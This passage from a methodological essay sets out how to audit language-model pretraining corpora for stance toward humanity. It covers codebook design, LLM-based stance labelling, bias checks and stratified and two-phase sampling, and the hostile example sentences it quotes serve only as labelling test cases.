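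8. "Congratulations to the human race on another year of not quite blowing itself up." The wording is praise and the meaning is a complaint, so the verdict is unfavourable, with a mark for irony. The author also seems relieved that we are still here, which makes continuation favourable. Feeling is unclear. People make this sort of joke out of fondness, but Svoboda thinks that comedy is also where a misanthrope is most likely to find comfort.

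9. "They quarrelled over everything and they sang to their dead, and the stars are duller without them." The holder of this eulogy for humankind is a narrator, speaking after the species has gone. Feeling is favourable, and so is continuation, because the narrator regrets the loss. The quarrelling is a fault and the singing a kindness, but the narrator doesn't weigh one against the other, so there is no overall moral verdict.

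10. "Whether the human race lasts another century or another week is all one to me." The author avows indifference about continuation, and that is the label. It shouldn't spread to welfare without further evidence, since a person could write this sentence in the morning and spend the afternoon looking after a sick neighbour.

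## Labelling stance toward humanity with language models

The open training corpora contain billions of passages, too many for people to label, so a language model has to label most of them. Researchers call this task stance detection, in which a program receives a text and a named target and reports the text's stance toward that target.

A sentence's emotional tone can differ from its stance toward humanity. A sentiment classifier, which rates tone, would probably label "The death of the last human being would be the saddest event in history" as negative, because nearly every strong word in it is gloomy. But its stance toward humanity is favourable, because calling human extinction the saddest event in history implies that humanity is valuable.

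The label also depends on which target the auditor names. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reprints a tweet that calls climate change the biggest terror threat in the world. The tweet is labeled "favor" because the target is the claim that climate change is a real concern. If the target were climate change itself, the same words would count as opposition.

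*Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a stance as a public statement and an attitude as a private evaluation, and notes that the two can differ. By these definitions, an audit of text can measure only stance. This limitation matters little for training text, because a model learns from what people wrote, whatever they privately felt.

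Stance detection methods differ in how much labelled text about the target they need. In-target detection needs the most, because the classifier learns from labelled texts about the same target it will be used on. A 2016 competition supplied labelled tweets about atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and abortion. An auditor of attitudes toward humanity would first have to collect and label a set of texts about humanity.

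In cross-target detection, the classifier learns from texts about one target and labels texts about another. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that the performance of models trained on several targets at once depends on how closely related those targets are, and the same presumably applies to cross-target detection. Few targets are closely related to humanity as a whole. Texts about nations or religions would probably mislead the classifier, since they so often set one group against another.

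Zero-shot detection uses no labelled examples of the target. The auditor describes the task to a large language model, and the model returns a label, though any such model has already been trained on a great deal of text about human beings.

### How well models do

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, collected posts by 240 users of the Chinese platform Weibo. Models had to find the targets in each post and the stance toward each. The team reports F1, a score that combines precision P (the share of reported labels that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases that the model finds):

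F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4o scored 74.45 out of 100 on stance from written instructions alone, and the much smaller Llama3-8B scored 59.52. The best result, 79.26, came from a seven-billion-parameter model that the team trained further on its own labelled posts.

An auditor would probably get lower scores than these from the same models. The team scored stance only where a model had found the right target. During annotation, it had also removed about a third of the posts (36,379 of 107,310) as contradictory, ambiguous or lacking a clear target, and an auditor can't leave such texts out. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Ceron and colleagues got slightly higher figures from GPT-5.4 mini, though on English documents about policy.

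Telling one kind of attitude from another is harder. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks for emotion, judgement of people's behaviour or character, and appreciation of things. The emotion and judgement labels are close to "feeling" and "moral verdict" in the scheme proposed above. Agreement among the students ranged from about zero in some subject areas to 0.54 in the best, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that also works for more than two annotators and for ratings on a scale. A model the team fine-tuned reached an F1 of 0.77.

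Some of the disagreement came from weak English and a lack of time to discuss hard cases. But one mistake would be just as easy to make when labelling stance toward humanity. A speaker mentioned "a bunch of people" who didn't like the music. One student labelled the listeners' dislike of the music, and the other labelled the speaker's judgement of the listeners. The guidelines required them to label only the speaker's feelings, so the first student was wrong to label the listeners'.

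### The Chirper.ai study

The nearest precedent for treating humanity as the target of a stance uses text written by models. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed Chirper.ai, a social network on which every user is a language-model agent. Most agents start with a short description of their character, then post, reply, like and follow without human interference. The data cover about 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

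Humans were the seventh most popular topic. Some agents used the hashtag #KillAllHumans and others used #SaveHumanity. According to an emotion classifier, posts about humans showed 25.5% less joy and slightly more anger, disgust and fear than posts overall, but also 12.5% more optimism.

To measure stance, Hashemi and Macy gave the posts about humans to GPT-4o mini. They told it to decide whether the author had a "positive, negative, neutral, or irrelevant opinion towards humans", and to return only the category. They discarded the posts labelled irrelevant and scored the others +1, −1 or 0. An agent's leaning is the average score s over its t remaining posts:

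leaning = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ) / t

The leanings formed two clear poles, one near −1 and the other near +1.

Part of this pattern may come from how the scores are calculated. An agent with a single post about humans can only score −1, 0 or +1, while an agent with ten posts scores −1 or +1 only if all ten agree. Hashemi and Macy kept only agents with at least five political posts when they mapped political polarisation, but they report no such minimum for the leaning toward humans. The most violent hashtag, #KillAllHumans, involved only 91 agents, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights.

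The instructions to GPT-4o mini also didn't define "humans", so a complaint about one rude person and a condemnation of the species could get the same label. They mentioned only the views of "the author", which left no way to record a view that a post quotes or mocks. On Chirper.ai, even the author is a kind of character, because each agent writes in the role its backstory describes. The instructions allowed only a single overall label of positive, negative or neutral, which couldn't show that an agent thought people were wicked but wished them well.

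The line between "neutral" and "irrelevant" was also unclear. Hashemi and Macy defined "irrelevant" as having no discernible opinion toward humans and did not define "neutral". "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" could reasonably get either label. The choice affects the agent's average, because a neutral post pulls it toward zero while an irrelevant one is excluded.

The appendix includes the full prompt but reports no comparison between these labels and human ones. The reasons it gives for using GPT-4o mini are the model's low cost and its strong performance on stance detection in general.

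Hashemi and Macy labelled political ideology more carefully. They had GPT-4o mini label each political post three times, in the role of a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, and used the majority label. Two graduate students labelled the 5,488 posts that had no majority. On the 500 posts that both students labelled, their kappa was 0.68. When Hashemi and Macy repeated the whole procedure on 5,000 posts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 95% of the labels were the same. Neither figure measures how often the model's label matched a careful reader's, because the kappa compares the two students and the 95% compares the two models.

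The label for humans seems to track something stable. Hashemi and Macy trained a small classifier to predict from an agent's backstory whether it leaned for or against humans. Its F1 was 80, rising to 83 when it also had the posts and leanings of the agent's neighbours in the network. It could not have predicted random labels. But it could have done just as well if GPT-4o mini had simply labelled angry posts negative, because agents with angry characters presumably have angry backstories.

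### Why later statistics can't repair a vague definition

Halterman and Keith (2025) argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that if the definition in a short prompt like this one is incomplete, an auditor can't fix the results afterwards by correcting them against a few hundred human labels. Statistical correction can remove the bias from annotators misapplying a clear rule, but it can't supply a rule for cases the codebook doesn't cover.

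As an example, Halterman and Keith compared how four codebooks that researchers use to record protests in news reports define "protest". One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, another requires "a large number" of people and includes riots, and a third sets no minimum size. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows therefore counts as a protest in some datasets but not in others. Halterman and Keith don't consider any of the four definitions more accurate than the rest, since each suits a different purpose.

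Before language models, researchers had to settle what a label covered so they could train human annotators, who would ask whether a strike counts as a protest or how many people must be present. A language model given only the word "protest" can return plausible labels even when researchers haven't settled these questions, which Halterman and Keith describe as failing silently. The word "humans" in Hashemi and Macy's prompt carries the same risk.

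Halterman and Keith tested their argument in a simulation where peaceful protests raised an outcome slightly and violent ones lowered it sharply. In each of 250 runs, they estimated the effect of peaceful protest by combining 10,000 noisy machine labels with 1,000 expert ones, using a standard correction method. The estimates were right on average when the codebook excluded violence, and better machine labels made them more precise. When the codebook didn't mention violence, the estimates were wrong no matter how accurate the machine labels were.

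Suppose, for example, that an auditor wants to know what share of 1,000 passages about human beings wish people ill. Of these, 150 do, and another 100 urge everyone to stop having children, out of pity. The codebook's only question is whether a passage is "hostile to humanity", and the human annotators and the model both label all 250 hostile. Because their labels agree perfectly, the correction changes nothing, and the audit reports 25% hostility, although only 15% of the passages wish people ill.

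The argument assumes that every text has one right label once the codebook is complete, and Halterman and Keith explicitly leave subjective tasks aside. Labelling attitudes toward humanity is partly subjective, and Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that such tasks often have no single correct answer that people agree on. For example, some jokes about the human race will stay ambiguous under any set of rules.

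This weakens Halterman and Keith's proposed standard for a complete codebook, that two experts who have only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. Ceron and colleagues' annotators fell well short of that on ordinary policy issues. But an auditor should still settle the questions that rules can settle. In a pilot, the auditor can go through the disagreements one by one. If the codebook has no rule for a passage, it needs one. If the rule was clear and an annotator misapplied it, the annotator needs practice. If two careful readers still differ after discussion, the passage should stay in the gold set with both labels.

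This work doesn't have to take long. Halterman and Keith outline a good process in which an analyst spends two weeks writing the definition and a day labelling examples by hand, and the model costs $10.

### A better set of instructions

The following proposed instructions for a labelling model still need testing. They apply the definitions in the previous section, which the model would also receive.

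1. Copy out each phrase that refers to human beings in general. If there is none, answer "no mention" and stop. If the reference of "we" or "people" is unclear, answer "target unclear".
2. For each attitude toward humanity, name the holder: the author, a quoted person, a narrator or a character. If the holder is not the author, state whether the author endorses the attitude, rejects it or leaves the matter open.
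3. For each holder, label moral verdict, feeling, trust, welfare and continuation separately. The choices are favourable, unfavourable, mixed, avowed indifference and no stance.
4. For every label except "no stance", copy the shortest piece of text that supports it.
5. Use "no stance" unless the text gives evidence for that particular attitude. Do not infer one attitude from another.
6. Flag irony, and flag claims about human nature or about a particular period.

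An audit is most likely to lose material unnoticed when searching for mentions of humanity. A search for "human" and "mankind" is easy, but it misses phrases like "we have emptied the seas" and "your species". A search for "we" and "people" returns a large part of the web. A reasonable compromise is to search for a wide list of words, have a small model discard the clearly irrelevant passages, and have a person read several hundred of those to estimate how many real mentions the model discarded.

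Text can also imply a stance without mentioning its target. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that opposition to one politician may imply support for a rival. Similarly, "Dogs never lie to you" may be a complaint about people. The instructions are to leave such sentences unlabelled, which misses some true cases but avoids a lot of guessing about what the writer meant.

The holder comes before the attitude because students in Imamovic and colleagues' study easily confused the two. The separate labels distinguish the antinatalists in the example above from people who wish humanity harm.

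Copied evidence makes the labels easier to check. A program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the passage and reject the label if they don't. It can't detect a real quotation attached to the wrong label, but the quotation lets a human checker review a record in seconds. If the same four words support an unfavourable label for all five attitudes, the model has probably made one judgement and repeated it.

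The label "no stance" has to be easy to assign, because most mentions of human beings contain no judgment of them. A separate "no mention" label avoids the confusion between neutral and irrelevant posts that occurred with Chirper.ai.

Two of the test sentences show what the longer instructions add. Sentence 5 was "Every human life holds more pain than joy, so the kind thing is for all of us to stop having children." Sentence 6 was "'Your species is a rash,' said the Admiral, 'and I have brought the ointment.'" The table lists the answers each set of instructions allows, which were worked out by hand, not by running a model.

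| Sentence | Hashemi and Macy's prompt | Proposed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Number 5 | "Negative" (the author wants humanity to end), "positive" (the author pities people) or "irrelevant" (the opinion is about life) | Holder: author. Welfare favourable ("the kind thing"). Continuation unfavourable ("all of us to stop having children"). No stance on the rest. |
| Number 6 | "Irrelevant" if the model separates the author from the Admiral, "negative" if it doesn't | Holder: character, endorsement open. Feeling unfavourable ("a rash"). Welfare and continuation unfavourable ("I have brought the ointment"). No stance on the rest. |

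Three of the four categories are defensible for number 5, so the label depends on which part of the sentence the model happens to weigh most. The best available answer for number 6 removes the sentence from the data, even though it contains a wish to exterminate the human race. That sentence might never have reached the model, because it doesn't contain the word "human".

The longer instructions give the model more chances to make a mistake, because each passage can produce several records with five labels each. Halterman and Keith also warn that models handle long inputs less well, so a more detailed codebook may lead to fewer errors from unclear definitions but more errors in applying them. Splitting the task should help. A short prompt would find the mentions, and the model would then apply the full codebook only to passages that contain one.

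### From 400 passages to 13 million

A large model can label tens of thousands of passages at a reasonable price, but not a whole corpus. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026), a study of storytelling in Dolma, avoids this cost by training a small classifier on a large model's labels. It rates three-sentence passages on 11 features, such as how far a passage presents events from a character's point of view, how strongly it situates the reader in a place, and whether one event causes the next.

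One researcher labelled 400 passages by hand, and two other people labelled part of the set to check agreement. The team then compared labels from the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and Gemma4-31B with the human labels. None of the models was best at everything. The team chose Gemma because it was good enough and cheap, and had it label 25,000 passages. The team used these labels to train two copies of RoBERTa, a small older language model that runs quickly on millions of texts. Together the copies form a classifier called NarraBERT, which scored about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents.

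The team measured agreement at each step, using alpha for the features of character and setting and F1 for the links between events.

| Comparison | Character and setting (alpha) | Links between events (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators with each other | 0.75 and 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Three language models with human labels, on average | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| NarraBERT with human labels | 0.68 | 0.75 |

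The small classifier, NarraBERT, was almost as accurate as the large language models. For character and setting, the team tested the language models on one half of the 400 passages and NarraBERT on the other, so NarraBERT was tested on passages that had not been used to choose its teacher model. There were too few events to split, so both tests used the same ones. NarraBERT also did worse on some features than its average suggests, with an alpha of only 0.52 on the worst. A stance audit should likewise publish agreement for each of the five attitudes, because good agreement on feeling would not imply good agreement on continuation.

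This design is hard to copy for stance because most passages have a setting of some sort, but few express a view of humanity. If, for illustration, one passage in 200 expressed one, a random sample of 25,000 would contain only 125. That is far too few to train a classifier when they are divided among five attitudes and two directions.

Johnson and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Only 35% of their passages contained the two events needed to judge a link, so they drew a separate training set that favoured passages with many events. This gave them 61,000 pairs of events, compared with 24,000 from an ordinary sample. A stance audit could similarly favour passages where the mention-finder has found a mention.

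A sample enriched in this way is good for training, but its raw percentages don't describe the corpus. The team gives the same warning about its own 13 million passages, in which it deliberately overrepresented narrative.

For stance, it may be better to use the small classifier earlier, to find passages that mention humans as a kind, and then have a large model label those in full. A model like RoBERTa can label stance cheaply, but it can't identify who holds an attitude or quote the evidence. If the classifier kept 2% of 13 million passages, for example, the large model would have 260,000 to label. This would cost more than NarraBERT did, but the audit would still record who holds each attitude and the evidence for it.

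A small classifier trained on a large model's labels also learns that model's mistakes. If the large model regularly takes sarcasm literally, 13 million more labels won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires human labels, and Johnson and colleagues needed several months of discussion and recalibration to label 400 passages.

### Errors to expect with this target

Irony is common in writing about humanity. Song and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 came close to human performance on political stance but still had trouble with sarcasm. Current models are much stronger, but an auditor would have to test them on writing about humanity before trusting them. A model that missed the irony could mistake a complaint for praise, such as "Well done, humanity" under a photograph of an oil spill, or affection for hostility, such as "Humans are the worst, one of them just drove two hours to bring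 me soup".

A random gold set may contain only a few ironic passages, so annotators should collect an extra batch of them and report the error rate on it separately. It may also help to have the model paraphrase what the writer means in plain words before it assigns a label. If leaving out the passages flagged as ironic changes the audit's main result, the auditors should report that.

Splitting long documents into passages causes a different kind of error. Three-sentence passages like those used by Johnson and colleagues are short enough for a model to read closely, but one from the middle of a novel may not show who is speaking. If the Admiral's speech runs for four pages, most passages from it will contain neither his name nor a quotation mark, and a model might reasonably mistake them for an essay by the author. The auditor can supply the title and preceding page with each passage. To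 test whether this is enough, annotators could label 200 passages with access to the whole document and count how often the model names a different holder than they do.

The stance records for each holder in a document should stay separate. Johnson and colleagues average the passages of each document, which makes sense for a quality such as concreteness, but averaging stance would make a novel with a hateful villain and an affectionate narrator look neutral.

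The labelling model may also be biased about humans. Developers train assistants to be considerate to their human users, so a model might treat ordinary criticism of humans as more hostile than it is, or read real contempt charitably, as a call to do better. Post-training can change a model's answers on related questions, as the *Worldviews* study found for the belief that the world is good. A second model is only a partial safeguard, since it may have had similar training.

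Hashemi and Macy's three political personas suggest a partial remedy. An auditor could have the model label each passage three times, taking the role of a misanthrope, an admirer of humanity and a neutral reader. A person would then review the passages on which the three labels disagree. But the same model would produce all three labels, so any bias the personas share would remain.

A more direct check, proposed here, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the species they name, such as "The valley would be better off without humans" and "The valley would be better off without goats". The auditor changes the target in the instructions to match each sentence. Both sentences are unfavourable to their target, so the model should give them the same label.

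The pairs need to be chosen carefully, because the same statement can mean different things about different species. Saying that humans kill their rivals' young accuses them of wrongdoing, while saying it of lions only describes their behaviour. The test should therefore use sentences that state their evaluation explicitly. It should also include an invented species that can reason and be blamed for its actions, such as settlers from another planet in a story.

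Suppose a model labels 200 such pairs. It marks both sentences unfavourable in 142 pairs, neither in 22, only the sentence about humans in 28, and only the one about the other species in 8. The 164 pairs with matching labels give no evidence of bias in either direction. If the model were unbiased, the other 36 should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would then occur by chance about once in 840 tries.

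Human annotators should label the same pairs. If their labels show the same gap, the wording probably means something harsher when it refers to humans, and the model has labeled it correctly. Only the part of the gap that doesn't appear in the annotators' labels counts as the model's bias.

The auditor should also run favourable pairs, such as "Most humans are gentle if nobody frightens them" and the same sentence about wolves. A model that labels too much text as hostile toward humans may also label too much as affectionate. If it inflates both by the same proportion, net stance stays the same, but the share of text that takes any stance comes out too high.

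## Choosing which text to sample

An auditor with a codebook and a tested labelling model still has to decide which passages to label. That choice depends on what the audit should measure, and "the share of the corpus that is hostile to humanity" could mean several different numbers.

### What the share is a share of

A hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents contains 790 shop pages and 200 forum posts, each 200 tokens long, and ten novellas, each 20,000 tokens long. Forty of the forum posts contain one 25-token sentence that is hostile to humanity. Twenty others contain one favourable sentence of the same length. In two novellas, a villain rails against the human race for 2,000 tokens, and in four others, the narrator writes about it with affection for 2,000 tokens. The model is trained on each novella four times and on everything else once.

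| Unit | Hostile | Favourable | Net stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | 24 (2.4%) | −0.27 |
| Passages of 100 tokens | 80 of 3,980 (2.0%) | 100 (2.5%) | +0.11 |
| Tokens | 5,000 of 398,000 (1.3%) | 8,500 (2.1%) | +0.26 |
| Tokens, counting repeats | 17,000 of 998,000 (1.7%) | 32,500 (3.3%) | +0.31 |

The labels are the same in every row, but the corpus is hostile on balance when counted by documents and favourable when counted by any other unit, because most complaints are in short posts and most affection is in a few long stories. Doubling the passage length to 200 tokens also raises the hostile share of passages from 2.0% to 3.0%, because one hostile sentence in a forum post then marks twice as much text as hostile.

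Real corpora show similar gaps. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) found a "content farm" of machine-generated pages in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual companion to FineWeb. The farm made up 5.32% of the documents but 12.3% of the words, because its pages averaged 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus.

One formula covers all these units. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use it at Pinterest to estimate how much of what users see breaks the site's rules:

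prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Yⱼ is 1 if item j breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Cⱼ is the number of times users viewed it. The team weights by views because posts can differ greatly in how many people see them. For training text, Cⱼ can be 1 for every document, the number of tokens in the document, or that number multiplied by how many times the model reads the document. In the last two cases, Yⱼ is the fraction of the document that is hostile.

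The last of these weightings comes closest to what the model is trained on, because the pretraining loss has one term for every token each time the model processes it. The document count is a better measure of how many writers hold a view. An audit can calculate both from the same labels and publish them.

Developers repeat some text deliberately. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a language model whose developers gave a web page a weight of three if the crawl had two to five copies of it, and a weight of ten if it had more than a thousand. Multiplying tokens by these weights probably exaggerates the influence of the most repeated pages, because a model learns less from each additional pass over the same text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to about four passes were nearly as useful as fresh text, and finds that this number grows with the amount of training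 per parameter. An auditor could count up to four passes in full and report how much the result changes if the rest count too. But these studies concern a model's general performance, and repetition might affect its attitudes differently.

The auditor also has to say which version of the corpus the share describes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports assembling a pool of eight trillion tokens of web text, then filtering it by quality and changing the balance of topics before training. A share measured in the pool may therefore differ from the share in the text used for training.

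### Uniform samples and what they cost

In a uniform sample, every unit has the same chance of selection. Ceron and colleagues drew their sample by reservoir sampling, which suits a corpus too large to store because the program never holds more documents than the sample size.

The method is fair to early and late documents alike. Document i enters with probability N/i and takes the place of a random member. Document i + 1 then replaces it with probability N/(i + 1) × 1/N, or 1/(i + 1). Document i therefore survives that step with probability i/(i + 1). Its chance of still being in the sample at the end of a stream of T documents is

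N/i × i/(i + 1) × (i + 1)/(i + 2) × … × (T − 1)/T = N/T

Everything except N and T cancels, so the position in the stream makes no difference.

A uniform sample of documents is a poor way to estimate a share of tokens. In the invented corpus, the novellas hold half the tokens, but a sample of 100 documents would contain only one novella on average and none about a third of the time. Dobi and colleagues use a weighted kind of reservoir sampling that solves this. For each document, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes

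key = −ln(U) / w

and keeps the documents with the smallest keys. If the weight w is the number of tokens, a novella's key is on average a hundredth of a forum post's. As long as the sample is a small part of the corpus, each document's chance of selection is then nearly proportional to its length.

The auditor can then take one random passage from each selected document. Every passage in the corpus has nearly the same chance of selection, and the sample can't include twenty extracts from one villain's speech, when the auditor would learn almost as much from a single extract.

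Uniform sampling becomes expensive when the text of interest is rare. With prevalence p and n independent labels, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose that 0.2% of passages are hostile to humanity and the auditor wants a standard error of one tenth of that, or 0.02 percentage points. Solving for n gives

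n = 100 × (1 − p) / p = 100 × 0.998 / 0.002 = 49,900

Labeling 50,000 passages by hand takes about 417 hours at 30 seconds each. Ceron and colleagues' student annotator spent 22 hours on 200 whole documents, answering eight questions about each. At that rate, 50,000 documents would take 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

All this labelling yields only about 100 hostile passages, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. If the auditor wants separate figures for ten kinds of hostile passage, each figure is based on about ten cases and has a standard error of about a third of its value. A language model can label 50,000 passages cheaply, but then the model's labelling errors also affect the estimate.

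### Searching for words

An auditor might search the whole corpus for words such as "humanity" instead of sampling it. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, showed that this is practical for very large corpora. They built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion tokens from the training data of Apertus, a family of open Swiss language models. This took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the models.

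The index stores text without web formatting, capital letters or accents. A phrase search finds words in a given order, and a setting called slop limits how many other words may come between them. With a slop of 0, "climate change" matches only the two words side by side. With a slop of 1 it also matches "climate and change", and with a slop of 2 "climate action and change". A higher slop finds more variations, but they can have opposite meanings. A search for "humanity is virus" with a slop of 1 would find both "humanity is a virus" and "humanity is no virus".

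Words are also poor evidence of what a page is about. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for a list of slurs and other hostile terms and found at least one in more than 1.2 billion English documents. Many of the most frequent matches across languages were ordinary words such as "dying" and "killing". Their search for dangerous chemicals found many mentions of glycerine and nitric acid, which they expect were mostly on pages unrelated to making weapons. A search for "human" and "humanity" would similarly return pages about human resources departments, human error and crimes against humanity.

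The passages that the search misses are harder to see. A search for "human", "humans", "humanity" and "mankind" finds five of the ten test sentences in the codebook. Adding "people" finds two more. The remaining three are the lament that begins "We knew what the smoke would do", the Admiral's remark about "your species", and the eulogy that refers to humankind only as "they". Two of these come from fiction, so an audit based on this search would probably undercount characters and narrators. No list of words for humanity would find an implied target, as in "Dogs never lie to you".

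Search is still useful for collecting rare examples for a gold set and for counting a fixed phrase exactly. It can't show what share of all hostile text contains that phrase.

### A cheap screen, then careful labels

Two-phase sampling needs fewer labels than uniform sampling and still covers text that no keyword would find. The auditor first draws a large random sample and runs a quick screen on all of it. Annotators then label random passages from each resulting group, sampling the group likely to express a stance on humanity at a much higher rate than the others.

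In a hypothetical audit, the auditor draws a million passages, and the screen flags 50,000 as possible remarks about humanity. Annotators label 13,400 passages.

| Group | Share of the random sample | Passages labelled | Hostile | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5% | 5,400 | 194 | 3.59% |
| Not flagged | 95% | 8,000 | 2 | 0.025% |

The estimate multiplies each group's rate by its true share of the random sample:

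prevalence = 0.05 × 3.59% + 0.95 × 0.025% = 0.20%

Its standard error is about a tenth of the estimate, which a uniform sample would need almost four times as many labels to match.

If the auditor ignored the groups and divided 196 hostile passages by 13,400 labels, the result would be 1.46%, seven times too high, mostly because so many flagged passages were chosen for labeling. Johnson and colleagues warn for the same reason that the absolute shares in their narrative-rich sample don't apply to raw Dolma. Reweighting requires the auditor to know each passage's chance of selection. Nobody knows that chance for passages collected by browsing, so they can't be used to estimate prevalence.

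The 8,000 unflagged passages are worth labelling even though they produce only two hits, because those two hits account for 12% of the estimate and nearly two-thirds of its variance. Four hits instead of two would raise the estimate to 0.23%. An auditor who labelled only the flagged group would report 0.18% and could not tell how much the screen had missed. Because the estimate depends on so few cases, its confidence interval needs special care.

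Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of this design, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from an existing classifier. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero. The estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item twenty times as likely to be sampled counts one-twentieth as much. Over a year of daily use, the risk score increased the share of rule-breaking items in the samples by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

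The team also tested the design in a simulation where 0.5% of items broke a rule. Using the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrates the sample on the riskiest items. This made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the plain score, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. When the team made the score less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by as much as 63%. A crude screen for remarks about humanity would therefore make an audit less precise without biasing it, provided annotators also label some of the text the screen rejects.

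### Which strata are useful

The flagged and unflagged groups are strata, parts of the corpus that the auditor samples separately and then weights by their true shares of the corpus. The auditor can also divide text by source, topic, format, date, language and whether it is fiction. These divisions show where hostile or favourable text comes from. The auditor can apply them to a single sample after labelling it, if each part has enough cases.

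Stratifying by format, topic or source will probably save fewer labels than the screen does. It improves precision only if the strata differ from each other, and Johnson and colleagues found that most variation in narrative features lies within these categories. The standard deviation within a single format was 89% of that in the whole sample, compared with 92% within a topic and 96% within a source. Stance may follow format more closely than narrative does, but a forum surely contains both misanthropes and people who disagree with them.

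*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, the standard tool for sorting web pages by topic and format. It has 24 topics, including politics, health, and science and technology, and 24 formats, including news articles, academic writing, tutorials and creative writing. The team had one large language model label 80,000 pages and a smaller one label a million, then used these labels to train classifiers small enough to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

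Dividing pages by format is probably more useful for measuring stance than dividing them by topic, because a page about war may be a news report, a sermon or a story. Format also adds information that topic doesn't. WebOrganizer's topics and formats scored about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Automatically clustering similar pages is no substitute for sorting them by format, because the clusters matched topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13).

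The creative-writing format is a reasonable first approximation to fiction, though it will miss novels that the classifier labels as something else. Knowing the source sometimes helps, but an auditor would still need to separate the many novels in Project Gutenberg, an archive of older books, from its essays and histories.

Other corpora have comparable labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens by document type and quality, among other properties, and Olmo 3's developers divided their web pool into 480 separate subsets by topic and quality. *propella-1* (2026) allows several content types for one document, which suits a page that both teaches and sells. But strata must not overlap, so the auditor would have to treat each combination of types as a stratum or choose one type per page.

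Dates need care because a crawl records when a program copied a page, which may be long after someone wrote it. For example, a Victorian sermon can enter a corpus in 2023. Crawl dates can still show sudden changes in the mix of text. The Slovak content farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the documents in a crawl from early 2023.

*FineWeb-CLaR* provides language and region labels for all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) took the language from the original corpora and inferred the region from each web address. They could assign a region to only 25.61% of documents, and they stress that the region doesn't show where the author lives. Even in the highest confidence tier, the inferred region matched the one declared in the page's code only 41.4% of the time.

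The team's labels for cultural themes are even weaker. Two people who sorted 100 topics into themes had a kappa of 0.25. They settled on a shared answer for 85 topics, and the automatic labels matched that answer for 22.4% of those. An auditor could reasonably stratify by the language labels and experiment with the region labels, but should not use the theme labels to report stance by cultural theme.

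Wrong stratum labels don't bias the estimate of overall prevalence. If a classifier puts some essays in the fiction stratum, the auditor can still sample from that stratum and weight the result by the number of documents the classifier put there, and the overall estimate will be right on average. But the separate figure for fiction will partly describe essays.

Al Ghussin and colleagues also show what can happen when a sample overrepresents one part of a corpus and nobody corrects for it. An early version of their analysis used all the non-English text but only about one-fiftieth of the English text. Several regions, including the whole Caribbean, appeared to have too little text on various cultural themes. These gaps disappeared when the team analysed the full corpus. Multiplying the English counts by fifty would probably have removed most of them too.

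### Rules that a model writes once

Šuppa and colleagues counted some kinds of text across a corpus of 26.5 million Slovak documents without having a model read them all. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 read-only tools for exploring the corpus and asked it to look for systematic defects. The model could run statistics freely but inspect at most 300 documents per run. For each defect, it had to write an executable rule, such as one that selects all pages from certain web hosts, and a program then counted the matches in the full corpus.

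Three runs, at \$2.21 to \$2.84 each, produced seven different rules. Running all seven on the full corpus took 0.7 seconds, while the team estimates that classifying every document with the same model would cost \$12,000 to \$90,000. A native speaker then labelled documents without knowing which rule, if any, had selected them. For six of the rules, 53% to 100% of the labelled documents were defective, compared with 8% of a random control group. For the seventh, 7% were defective, about the same as in the control group.

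The count is exact only for documents that match the rule. The rule for the content farm matched 1,408,437 documents, which make up 5.32% of the corpus. The speaker judged 19 of them and found 74% defective, so defective pages from this source make up about 3.9% of the corpus. That estimate is considerably uncertain because the sample is so small. The team doesn't know how many similar pages the rules missed.

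The approach would not work for stance on its own, because all seven rules use information such as web addresses and language scores, which can't show what a novelist, for example, thinks of humanity. But a model could use this information to find places where stance is concentrated, such as an antinatalist forum, an archive of sermons or a content farm that publishes the same inspirational essay thousands of times. The auditor would count the text in each of these exactly, sample each as a separate stratum and use two-phase sampling for the rest.

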